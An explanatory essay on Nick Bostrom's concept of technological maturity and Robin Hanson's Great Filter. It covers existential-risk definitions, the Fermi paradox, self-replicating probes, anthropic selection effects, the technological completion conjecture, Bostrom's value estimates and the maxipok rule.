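# Technological maturity and the Great Filter in thinking about existential risk

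## Existential risk and the apparent absence of alien civilisations

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early or permanently lose most of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and his later work on it relies heavily on the idea of technological maturity. Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when it can do nearly everything that technology could ever allow. Humanity is far from that point, and he considers never reaching it a catastrophe in itself.

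The economist Robin Hanson approached humanity's prospects by asking why the rest of the universe looks dead. His "Great Filter" is the combined improbability of the steps between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space and lasts. Some of those steps lie in humanity's past and others may lie ahead, and nobody knows which are the improbable ones.

### What counts as an existential risk

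People have told stories about the end of the world for about as long as they have written stories down, but the idea that humanity might go extinct as a natural event is recent. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, point out that scientists mostly denied that any species could go extinct until Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only mechanism scientists agreed could kill everyone was the slow running-down of the universe under the second law of thermodynamics. By 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists had publicly warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

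*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to bring an early end to the intelligent life that began on Earth or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom deliberately writes "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens*. If people's descendants changed so much that they no longer belonged to the same biological species, that need not be a catastrophe, and it might be a very good thing, depending on what they became. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean this wider group.

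The second half of the definition includes catastrophes in which nobody dies. Suppose one government ruled the whole world, stopped technological development, and had surveillance or mind-control techniques good enough that nobody could ever overthrow it. Bostrom (2002) describes this case in *Existential Risks* and gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as the familiar picture of it. Billions of people might live in reasonable comfort for as long as the Earth stays habitable, but this would still be an existential catastrophe because humanity would have permanently lost whatever it could have done beyond that level.

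A Nazi-style empire that covered the world and fell after ten years would be far worse to live through than a comfortable but permanent dictatorship. Yet Bostrom classes the empire as an endurable disaster, since humanity could eventually recover. A plague that killed 95 per cent of the world's population might also count as endurable, if the survivors could rebuild. The classification therefore depends mostly on permanence and surprisingly little on the amount of suffering. This is where the definition becomes controversial, because it groups the comfortable dictatorship with extinction but leaves out the decade of terror.

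Bostrom uses "risk" to mean a probability relative to what people know at the time. He counts the first detonation of an atomic bomb as an existential risk because there was some concern beforehand that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. Similarly, telescope observations that bear on whether alien civilisations exist can change how likely a reasonable person should think a future catastrophe is, even though they don't change whether it will happen.

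### Fermi's question

Enrico Fermi asked where the extraterrestrials were at a lunch with other physicists in 1950. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) takes its title from Fermi's question and sets out the facts that make it a serious one. The galaxy contains around 100 billion stars, and the observable universe contains around 100 billion galaxies, which makes roughly 10²² stars. Many of them have planets. When Bostrom wrote, astronomers had found several hundred planets outside the solar system. Most were giants, but only because small planets were very hard to detect with the methods of the time. Many planetary systems are much older than the Sun's, some by billions of years. A species that evolved in one of them at the pace of life on Earth would have had an enormous head start on humans.

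Nobody has seen any sign of an alien civilisation. By 2008 the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) had run for nearly fifty years without picking up a signal. Radio silence alone would be fairly weak evidence of absence, since a civilisation might not broadcast, or might not broadcast in this direction. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) relies more on the condition of the places astronomers can inspect. He expects advanced colonists to rearrange whatever they settle, and argues that humans would know by now if such colonists had taken over the Earth, rebuilt most of the asteroid belt or dismantled Jupiter. But physicists explain the planets, the nearby stars and other galaxies very well as the products of lifeless processes.

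Hanson concedes that much smaller colonies in the asteroid belt could be hard to detect. A distant planet whose inhabitants have reached about the present human level and stayed at home could also be hard to detect. The observation is therefore only that no civilisation appears to have reworked any part of the visible universe on a large scale, which is a narrower claim than that humanity is alone.

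### Self-replicating probes and the time to cross the galaxy

One proposed explanation for the Fermi paradox is that alien civilisations are too far away, since the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. The usual reply is that a civilisation could colonise the galaxy with von Neumann probes, which are self-replicating spacecraft named after John von Neumann, the mathematician who developed the concept of a universal constructor. Bostrom credits this colonisation scenario to Frank Tipler.

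A self-replicating probe, controlled by artificial intelligence, travels to another star and lands on a planet, moon or asteroid. It mines raw material, sets up equipment, builds several copies of itself and launches them towards further stars, where each copy repeats the process. The original civilisation has to launch only the first probe. If every probe produced just two successors, the 37th generation would number 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, which is more than Bostrom's figure for the stars in the galaxy. The probes' speed and the length of their stops therefore limit the spread, rather than the supply of probes.

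At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would take a million years to travel 100,000 light years. Bostrom adds time for building at each stop and concludes that probes could colonise every planet in the galaxy within "a couple of million years". At a hundredth of the speed of light, the travel alone would take ten million years, and he estimates a total of perhaps twenty million.

The crossing time also depends on how long the probes stop along the way. Suppose, for illustration, that they move in hops of ten light years, so that a crossing takes 10,000 hops. Pausing for a century after each hop adds a million years, which brings the faster crossing to two million years and matches Bostrom's figure. Pausing for 10,000 years each time would bring it to about 100 million years, which is only a little over 2 per cent of the age of the Earth. Bostrom says the exact numbers hardly matter, because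 intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve and any of these crossing times is short by comparison.

The calculation rules out distance as an explanation for the apparent absence of alien civilisations, but it does not show that anyone can build the machine, and nobody has. Bostrom thinks it is possible because no hard physical constraint seems to forbid it, and because space travel of any sort was science fiction half a century before he wrote. Humans might build it in decades or in millennia, a negligible difference on a planet's timescale. The argument is reasonable but indirect, as any argument about a technology that does not exist yet must be.

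The calculation also does not show that anyone would want to send probes. In *The Great Filter*, a mailing-list exchange, a correspondent suggested that advanced beings might satisfy their urge to explore inside simulated worlds. Hanson (1996) replied that he saw no reason why every member of every such society should lose interest in acquiring more matter and energy, and that one exception would probably be enough.

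### Observation selection effects

Intelligent life arose on Earth, the only planet that anyone has studied closely. This can seem to show that life must be common and that intelligent life has arisen on many other planets.

The problem with this argument is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because someone has to exist to have it. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* introduces the idea with an example that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches. That would be good evidence that the pond holds few smaller fish, unless the net cannot catch them. The need for an observer limits our evidence about planets in the same way, because only a planet with intelligent life in its history can be home to someone who wonders how common intelligent life is.

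It helps to put this in terms of probabilities. Take two hypotheses. On the "easy" one, intelligent life evolves on a large fraction of suitable planets. On the "hard" one, it evolves on one planet in a million billion, or 10¹⁵. If there were one suitable planet for each of the 10²² stars in the observable universe, the hard hypothesis would still give about ten million inhabited planets, so observers would exist either way. Write E for the evidence that an observer finds when looking into the origins of his or her own species, namely that it arose on a planet where intelligent life evolved. Every observer finds E, whichever hypothesis is true:

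P(E | easy) = P(E | hard) = 1

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities. The ratio is 1, so the odds do not change.

This reasoning no longer holds if the hard hypothesis makes intelligent life so improbable that it would most likely have arisen nowhere in the cosmos, because the existence of humans would then count against that hypothesis. The *Primer* also acknowledges that some philosophers reject the reasoning altogether. They hold that the fact to explain is that intelligent life arose on *this* planet in particular, which the easy hypothesis does make more probable. Bostrom thinks they misdescribe the evidence.

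Selection effects also make it unsafe to infer that life on Earth is very resilient from its survival for billions of years. As Bostrom argued in 2002, even if life on the vast majority of Earth-like planets dies out before intelligence evolves, observers will still find themselves on one of the lucky exceptions. Their planet's long history of life would give them no assurance about the future.

### How the two ideas developed

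On 22 August 1996, Hanson sent a mailing list an excerpt from the current version of his essay, also under the title *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1996). In the exchange nine days earlier, the people he answered included Nick Bostrom, who then signed himself "Niklas Bostrom". Hanson revised the essay until 15 September 1998.

Bostrom's 2002 paper defined existential risk and drew cautiously on the Great Filter. Given what biologists knew about evolution, he thought such arguments could not establish much about humanity's chances of becoming "posthuman", his term at the time for a condition in which technology has radically extended human capacities or replaced human biology. He was bolder in his 2008 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, which explicitly linked the filter to technological maturity. He argued that if almost all intelligent species die out before they master space colonisation, humanity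 must also expect to go extinct before it reaches technological maturity.

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), first circulated in draft in 2007, sorts possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In it, Bostrom also conjectures that, unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The 2013 paper defines technological maturity and uses it, instead of the posthuman condition, to classify existential risks.

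### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether technological maturity belongs in the definition of existential risk. Beard and Torres describe the first wave of research in the field as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Transhumanists hope to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits, so they will naturally see a permanent halt to technological progress as a disaster. Later researchers came to the subject by other routes, including disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Bostrom's classification counts a just and lasting civilisation with modest technology as a catastrophe, but a person can reject that view and still agree that extinction or a collapse without recovery would be one.

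The other disagreement is about whether the absence of visible aliens is evidence about humanity's prospects. On its own, the absence implies at most that some step between dead matter and a spreading civilisation is extremely improbable. If that step is in the past, such as the origin of life, humanity has already been lucky and the absence is no cause for alarm. If it lies ahead, very few civilisations at humanity's present stage get much further. Those who treat the absence as a warning have to explain why it makes the second possibility more likely, and selection effects make that hard to settle.

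From a great distance, a civilisation that stopped developing and lived contentedly on its home planet would look the same as one that had destroyed itself. So even if the Great Filter lies ahead of us, it need not be extinction.

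## What Bostrom means by technological maturity

In 2013 Bostrom defined technological maturity as having capabilities that bring both economic productivity and "control over nature" close to the highest level that anyone could feasibly achieve. The definition does not include happiness, justice or good judgement, so an observer could in principle establish that a civilisation was mature without judging whether it was a desirable place to live.

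### The definition clause by clause

Bostrom defines technological maturity by capability, so a mature civilisation does not have to use its technologies or even to have built them. He explains in a footnote that it is enough if the civilisation could develop and deploy them easily and quickly once it decided to. Superintelligent machines that could rapidly invent whatever they wanted would therefore form a mature civilisation even before they had invented anything, and so would people who could settle other stars but preferred to stay at home. Present-day humanity does not qualify merely because its descendants might gain these capabilities after a thousand years of work. Bostrom does not specify how quickly a civilisation must be able to develop the technologies.

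Bostrom's use of "technology" covers more than machines. In 2009 he described it as useful information that people can pass on through culture, and his examples included language, double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order* as well as tractors. (Strictly, the technology is the knowledge of how to make a tractor, not the tractor itself.) Methods of organising people therefore count as technology, but the 2013 paper treats worldwide coordination as something a technologically mature civilisation might still lack.

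Economic productivity is how much a civilisation can make from given resources, which is different from wealth. A civilisation with excellent methods may still have few resources. Bostrom expects a newly mature civilisation to own a single planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. Since nothing can travel faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually obtain.

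Bostrom's examples illustrate what "control over nature" involves. A mature civilisation could presumably colonise space on a large scale with von Neumann probes. It could redesign human biology through advanced biotechnology or molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects to atomic precision. It could also build computers powerful enough to run sentient, superintelligent artificial minds and emulations of whole human brains. In the emulation process Bostrom described in 2009, microscopes would scan a preserved brain slice by slice, software would reconstruct its network of neurons from the images, and a supercomputer would run the reconstruction using models of how each type of neuron behaves. If this worked, the original person's memory and personality would continue as software. These examples indicate a level of ability rather than a complete list, because Bostrom thinks a mature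 civilisation might have other powers that nobody today can imagine.

The level has to be close to the maximum, but Bostrom does not say how close. He also gives no way of combining productivity and control into one measure. This vagueness matters little when judging present-day humanity, which is clearly not mature. It would matter more for a civilisation that had colonised a few hundred star systems and then stopped inventing things.

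"Feasibly" is the hardest word to interpret in the definition. Bostrom uses it to mean what a civilisation could achieve "in the fullness of time and in the absence of catastrophic defeaters". The maximum therefore does not depend on what people could build this century, and a nuclear war that ended all research would not lower it. A harder case is a machine that the laws of physics permit but no civilisation could ever work out how to build. It presumably lies outside the feasible maximum, so a civilisation could be mature without it.

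### From posthumanity to maturity

Before Bostrom used technological maturity as his dividing line, he used posthumanity, which in 2002 meant a society of technologically enhanced beings. He sorted existential risks into four categories by whether humanity reached that stage and what happened to it afterwards. The categories' names allude to T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper".

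| Category in 2002 | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Someone releases self-replicating microscopic robots that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Civilisation collapses, and the survivors cannot rebuild it because the easily mined coal, oil and minerals have gone |
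| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded mind improves itself until it overpowers everyone else, then stops them from uploading |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything of value | Competition between rapidly copying minds eliminates those that spend resources on anything unproductive |

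The crunches include "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult. Bostrom accepted the implication that failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, whatever else happened.

People who had the means to enhance themselves but all declined could be technologically mature in the 2013 sense, because maturity depends on what people can do. They would not be posthuman in the 2002 sense, which requires that people have actually changed.

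Bostrom's 2009 usage falls between the two. By then he used "posthuman condition" to mean any level of technological or economic development that radically changed the human condition, and it no longer had to involve direct changes to human nature. A world of emulated minds would qualify, for instance, because of the size of its population or because its inhabitants could live indefinitely. This is still a much lower standard than technological maturity, since a civilisation whose members lived for many centuries might count as posthuman with most possible technologies still undiscovered.

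### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

In *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machine intelligence, Bostrom introduced a lower threshold than technological maturity, the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the book's sixth chapter, explains that a set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton with them could take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton is a single agent at the highest level of organisation, with no opponents and no internal conflict it cannot settle. It could be a tyranny, but Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that it could also be a democratic world government. A singleton is wise if it is patient and understands existential risks well.

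The threshold appears to be low. *Superintelligence 8* says that humanity's own intelligence is enough to meet it, as are some sets of skills strong in only a few narrow areas. This is likely because a patient agent with no rivals can take as long as it needs to invent whatever it lacks. Such an agent stands to gain enormous resources. The summary estimates that the matter and energy humanity might ultimately reach could support 10⁸⁵ or more computational operations, which it equates with 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives.

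So humanity may have passed this threshold while remaining very far from maturity. If so, it needs unity and patience more than greater intelligence to get there. Humanity lacks both, and the threshold is defined for an agent that has them. This definition also makes the result less encouraging than it first sounds, because an agent assumed to have no enemies and to avoid existential catastrophes has already escaped most of what might stop it.

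### The technological completion conjecture

None of this establishes that humanity would ever become technologically mature. In 2009, Bostrom conjectured that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". This technological completion conjecture is his main reason for expecting humanity to reach maturity, provided that it survives and keeps working at it.

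Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where people pour determines where the piles first build up, but if they keep pouring, the sand eventually fills the whole box. In the same way, governments can bring one technology forward by funding it and hold another back by neglecting it, but the neglected technology eventually arrives too. Someone may reach it by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route easy enough to need very little effort.

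Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might depend on a technology that is consistent with physical law and available materials but too difficult to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop an essential technology but never do so, even though research in general continues, perhaps because of a lasting taboo on that line of work. A person can also accept the conjecture but argue that its condition will not hold, because research will effectively stop before all the capabilities it covers have been obtained.

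The words "important basic" matter in Bostrom's hypothesis. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, originally included them, but its current version extends the hypothesis to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. That is much harder to believe, because there must be endless possible devices that nobody will ever have a reason to invent, and a single one of them would refute the wiki's version. Bostrom's version can still be true as long as the missing devices do not matter much.

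A civilisation could also reach maturity even if the conjecture is false. If a capability stays out of reach however long a civilisation tries, the conjecture is false, but that capability was never feasible, so lacking it does not keep the civilisation below the feasible maximum. A taboo is different because it stops people from developing a capability they could have had. Even then, the civilisation might count as mature if it could drop the taboo and catch up quickly.

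Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science" to find out which capabilities are possible. Researchers use established physical laws and computer simulation to study systems that nobody can build yet. He considers this the best available method but does not claim it always gives a definite answer. By the time he was writing, researchers had already studied molecular nanotechnology a good deal in this way, but experts had not agreed on whether it was feasible.

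### Bostrom's arguments against a permanent plateau

If the conjecture is roughly right, a civilisation that avoids extinction will fail to reach technological maturity only if its research stops or it keeps collapsing. In 2009, Bostrom considered whether technology might stop advancing permanently and thought it unlikely.

Bostrom found it least plausible that humanity had already reached its final level. Development would then have stopped just after what the historian Vaclav Smil calls the most rapid and profound transformation in 5,000 years of recorded history. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost 50 times larger by 2100. That pace, about 4.5 per cent a year, can't continue indefinitely, because over a thousand years it would multiply the economy more than ten billion billion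 times. The trend is therefore a reason to doubt that development is ending now, but it is little help in predicting where development will end.

He also listed changes he could already foresee, such as control over the biochemistry of ageing. If people kept the death rate of a 20-year-old throughout their lives, they would live for about a thousand years on average. He asked readers who doubted such things whether they doubted that the technology was feasible at all or only that it would come soon. Someone who thinks it will take more than 50 years may not be willing to say it will take more than 10,000.

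A plateau somewhat above the present level needs a cause, and Bostrom considered several. Physical law does not seem to be one, since he saw nothing in it that forbids a posthuman condition or the technologies that would lead to it. Difficulty alone does not explain a permanent plateau either. If the route consists of a great many steps and each is feasible, it will still be completed eventually, even if that takes a long time.

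Technical difficulty could explain a plateau if the problem could not be solved in steps. Suppose every route to a posthuman condition required enormously complex systems that tolerated no errors. If engineers could neither develop these systems by trial and error nor test their parts separately, they might never get one to work. Bostrom connects this possibility with *Normal Accidents*, in which Charles Perrow argued that safety mechanisms often backfire because they add complexity. Hiring more guards for a site, for example, makes it more likely that an attacker can recruit one of them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had argued that software was already running into a complexity barrier.

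Bostrom answers that a barrier would have to block every field that could produce a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. This is a good answer about posthumanity but a weaker one about maturity, since a civilisation that had conquered ageing and failed at everything else would still be far from most people's idea of the maximum. To make it work for maturity, Bostrom would have to say that any technology that an unbreakable barrier blocks was never feasible.

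Bostrom treats barriers of social complexity in much the same way. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies add bureaucracy, infrastructure and armies to solve their problems until the extra organisation costs more than it returns. In his account, societies that fail to cut back eventually collapse. Bostrom objects that a permanent plateau requires stagnation, not collapse. He also finds it unclear that the necessary technologies would need a society much more complex than today's.

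The remaining explanation is that humanity decides to stop developing technology, or that its institutions stop development without anyone intending it. Bostrom thinks anyone who predicts this has to explain how enough people would come to oppose further development, how they would enforce a ban on every country and underground laboratory, and how the ban would last for tens of thousands of years. The explanation also can't rely on causes that would themselves produce a posthuman condition. A government that needed worldwide surveillance and mind control to freeze technology might change human life so much that the result counted as posthuman.

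That last objection does not carry over to maturity. A regime with excellent surveillance and drugs that kept its subjects obedient might pass the 2009 test for posthumanity and still be far below the feasible maximum. In 2013 Bostrom treated a permanent regime of this kind as a way of never reaching maturity. So the case against a deliberate halt is weaker for maturity than for the posthuman condition. Bostrom had also warned in 2002 that a halt could happen without a world government. Progress has stood still or gone backwards in many places for long periods, and he thought it might be less inevitable than it looks.

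He has a more general argument from time. If there is some chance in every period that a civilisation will break out of its rut, the rut is unlikely to last. Write p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the chance that a period of stagnation ends in each successive century, given that it has lasted until then. The chance that it lasts n centuries is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If stagnation has a constant 1 per cent chance of ending each century, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000. If the chance of ending instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, as it might under a government that keeps tightening its hold, stagnation has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting forever. Bostrom recognises an exception where the chance of escape falls towards zero fast enough, and he grants that a plateau could last longer than a cycle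 of collapse and recovery. The argument also gives no particular reason to expect maturity, since stagnation can end in extinction instead.

### Whether research gets too hard

The claim that a long sequence of feasible steps needs only time depends on how much harder the steps become. Bostrom raises this problem in discussing the "singularity hypothesis", the idea that technology will at some point advance extremely fast. A sceptic can object that researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more labour and intelligence.

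A made-up case shows how much depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose maturity is 100 steps away, the next step takes one year, and the world's research effort stays constant. If each step needs 10 per cent more work than the one before, all 100 take about 138,000 years, which is short compared with the billion years or so for which the Earth may remain habitable. If each step needs twice as much work, researchers complete only about 30 of the 100 in a billion years. Every step is feasible in both cases, but a civilisation in the second could continue its research for as long as the Earth was habitable and still not reach maturity.

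If research effort doubles along with difficulty, however, every step takes one year and the whole sequence takes a century. Human populations can't keep doubling like that, but machines might be able to for a time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that could meaningfully replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Bostrom made a similar point earlier about emulated minds, which could copy themselves in minutes or hours, and each copy would start with all the skills of the original.

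However, more intelligence may not bring a matching increase in power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who observed that most of the growth in brain size and complexity happened before humans appeared, and that it gave those earlier animals no spectacular power over nature. More minds would also need more energy and matter. A civilisation limited by the speed of light cannot keep doubling its supply of either, so steeply rising difficulty would eventually exceed its capacity.

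Returns from research can decline for two reasons, though. Large improvements may remain but take far more resources to achieve, in which case a civilisation could slow to a crawl far below the maximum. Or there may be little left to find, as when the last grains go into the corners of Bostrom's box, in which case the civilisation is already close to the maximum, which is all the definition requires. Declining returns are therefore a serious reason to doubt that maturity would come soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would come at all.

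### Whether maturity is possible, likely or good

Technological maturity is almost certainly possible in one sense, because some feasible maximum of technological capability must exist and maturity is defined as being close to it. The substantial claim is that this maximum is high enough for brain emulation and the colonisation of the galaxy to be feasible. The case for that is fairly strong for technologies that break no known physical law, although the machines involved exist only in calculations.

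The completion conjecture alone cannot settle whether humanity is likely to reach maturity, because it applies only while research continues. In 2002 Bostrom judged it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and thought the true figure might be considerably higher. He considered a crunch much less probable than a bang. He seems to think that humanity will probably develop its technology very far if it survives, and that the main doubt is whether it will survive.

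Technological maturity would not necessarily be good. Bostrom avoids calling the growth of technology "progress", because the word implies that things are getting better. Having a capability does not determine how people will use it. In 2013, Bostrom worried about several possible futures, including a rich and highly capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness. That civilisation would be fully mature, but it would arguably contain nobody who could benefit. He also thought that the order of events could matter. Civilisations that acquire certain technologies before they have enough insight and coordination to handle them might always destroy themselves, so the fastest route to maturity is not necessarily the best.

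Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers a future in which people develop superintelligence safely and use it wisely, and human labour becomes obsolete. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because nothing practical depends on human effort. At technological maturity, he writes, human nature itself becomes "entirely malleable". *New Book Summary*, a newsletter's digest of the book, explains its concept of maturity much as Bostrom defined it in 2013, as control over nature close to the maximum possible, with some limits remaining. It also says he calls the power to alter one's own internal states "autopotency". The Independent describes the most extreme version, a "plastic utopia" in which people can configure their bodies and mental states however they like.

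The meaning of the term has therefore changed little, but Bostrom now uses it for a different purpose. In 2013 he treated maturity as something humanity might fail to reach, whereas in *Deep Utopia* he supposes that humanity has reached it and asks what people would live for if they had no practical problems left.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* goes through Bostrom's ideas about what people could do at technological maturity. They could have perfect bliss on demand, but many would regard that as cheating, so he looks for occupations that would satisfy them. They could appreciate art with far better minds than ours, or enjoy small pleasures that never wear out, such as a cup of tea. They could play sports whose rules forbid the easy way, as climbers today walk up Everest although they could hire a helicopter. They could also keep up rituals and honour the wishes of dead grandparents, which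 no machine can do for them.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts that all of these would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could read a person's genes and predict exactly how much they would lift after two years of the perfect regimen, there would be little reason to hold the contest. The reviewer's favourite idea is one Bostrom mentions only in passing, that there could be zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. The reviewer wonders whether such a world would have its own Amish, who farmed knowing they would go hungry if the corn failed. A civilisation with such farms would be just as mature in Bostrom's sense, because it could replace them with something better whenever it chose.

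## The case for defining existential risk by technological maturity

In 2013 Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and, if so, in what condition. Humanity could die out first, survive without ever reaching maturity, reach it in a badly flawed form, or reach it in good condition and later lose its prospects. Most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction. Bostrom wanted people to consider the other failures too, because he thought they could destroy a comparable amount of value.

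### Four ways to fail

| Class | Does humanity reach maturity? | Subclass | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | None | A disaster with advanced biotechnology kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | No, although it survives | Unrecovered collapse | Civilisation falls, and the survivors lack a resource they need to rebuild it |
| | | Plateauing | A stable world regime blocks further technology |
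| | | Recurrent collapse | Civilisation keeps recovering and collapsing until humanity dies out |
| Flawed realization | Yes, but badly | Unconsummated realization | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| | | Ephemeral realization | Humanity splits into rival factions that can never reunite, and their competition ruins a good start |
| Subsequent ruination | Yes, with good prospects | None | Hostile aliens destroy a thriving civilisation |

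Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it comes early. If humanity achieved a reasonably large part of its potential and died out when the universe ran down, Bostrom would call that an existential success. He doesn't count on another species to take over if humanity dies out sooner. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years or so, and intelligence might evolve again in that time. But many disasters that killed every human would kill the other great apes too, and a new intelligent species might lack the qualities that we have reason to value.

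Each kind of stagnation needs a special explanation. Survivors of a collapse would normally rebuild, so something must stop them. Besides a missing resource, Bostrom suggests that the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or that somebody might discover an easy way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation and nobody could erase that knowledge. Recurrent collapse needs a stranger cause. It must be strong enough to topple civilisation every time but too weak to kill everyone, and keep working even though each new civilisation can learn from the last one's failure. Bostrom also notes that we live in the first cycle. If long series of collapses with similar populations were common, most people would live in later cycles.

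A flawed realization has to be both "dismal", meaning that humanity obtains only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediable", meaning that it has no feasible way to put this right. A slow start doesn't qualify. Bostrom considers even a delay of several million years brief, because a mature civilisation would collect nearly all its resources long after it matured.

Ephemeral realization and subsequent ruination can look alike because a splendid civilisation decays in both, but they differ in when things go wrong. In an ephemeral realization, humanity reaches maturity with a fault that makes the decline inevitable, such as being split into rival powers after the last good chance to unite has passed. The rivals might then fight, or race each other across space and use up the resources they reach. In subsequent ruination, the arrangements are sound when humanity reaches maturity,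 but something later destroys what they made possible.

An observer could identify extinction or stagnation without making a moral judgement. Identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires one, because somebody has to decide how much value humanity has missed. Nearly everyone would agree that things had gone badly wrong if a few people lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology lay unused around them, but cases that involve deep changes to human nature are much harder to judge.

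### How much value is at stake

Bostrom defines existential risk by technological maturity mainly because a mature civilisation could get far more value from each unit of matter and energy, and could collect both from far beyond the Earth. Permanently losing the chance to reach maturity is therefore, on the face of it, an enormous loss.

To put numbers on the loss, Bostrom makes the simplifying assumptions that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives or whether they already exist. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought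 the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war without survivors would destroy all the later history of civilisation.

Bostrom gives three estimates of how long that history could be and how many people could live in it:

- **On Earth.** A billion people living on the planet for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life between them. At a hundred years each, that is 10¹⁶ lives.
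- **Biological humans in space.** Bostrom assumes that one planet for every thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. Over the part of the universe that humanity could reach, he obtains at least 10³⁴ years of life, which corresponds to about 10¹⁶ such planets.
- **Emulated minds.** Efficient computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. If a human brain needs 10¹⁷, each star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. Over an average stellar lifetime of 5 billion years, all the reachable stars would support at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

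(Bostrom also expresses the last estimate as 10⁷¹ computational operations, but he seems to have left out the number of seconds in a year. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, 10⁵⁴ years of thought would take about 3 × 10⁷⁸.)

He then asks what a tiny reduction in existential risk would be worth. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸. Using only the estimate for Earth, the expected gain is

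10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

This is a hundred million lives, or a hundred times a million, as Bostrom says. For emulated minds he is more cautious and gives the estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He also considers a much smaller reduction in risk, one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

10⁵² lives × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

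The published article puts this at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. Bostrom's figures therefore give ten billion times more than he claims. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, because both numbers are far larger than the world's present population.

The calculation for Earth shows that extinction would be extremely serious, but it does little to show that permanent stagnation would be nearly as serious. A contented civilisation that stayed on Earth with modest technology for a billion years could still have all 10¹⁶ lives, although they might be less good than mature technology could make them. Stagnation looks almost as bad as extinction only if the larger estimates are roughly right. In that case, 10¹⁶ lives would be one part in 10³⁶ of the lives that emulated minds could have had. This form of the case for defining existential risk by maturity therefore depends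 on colonising space, and its largest numbers also depend on software being conscious.

Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to handle infinite values or extremely small probabilities in calculations like these. But he argues that people who reject the arithmetic can still want to avoid existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end or drastically limit that project. We may also have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us.

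### Maxipok

Bostrom derives a rule of thumb from the scale of the loss. The rule, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He recommends it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. He doesn't treat it as absolute, because there are other moral aims, but he thinks altruism is too scarce to use on projects that achieve far less.

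The implications of maxipok depend on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a treaty to freeze research would halve the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, but raise the chance of permanent stagnation from 5 to 12 per cent. Leaving other risks aside, the chance of an OK outcome would fall from 85 to 83 per cent, so maxipok would count against the treaty, although someone who cared only about preventing extinction would sign it.

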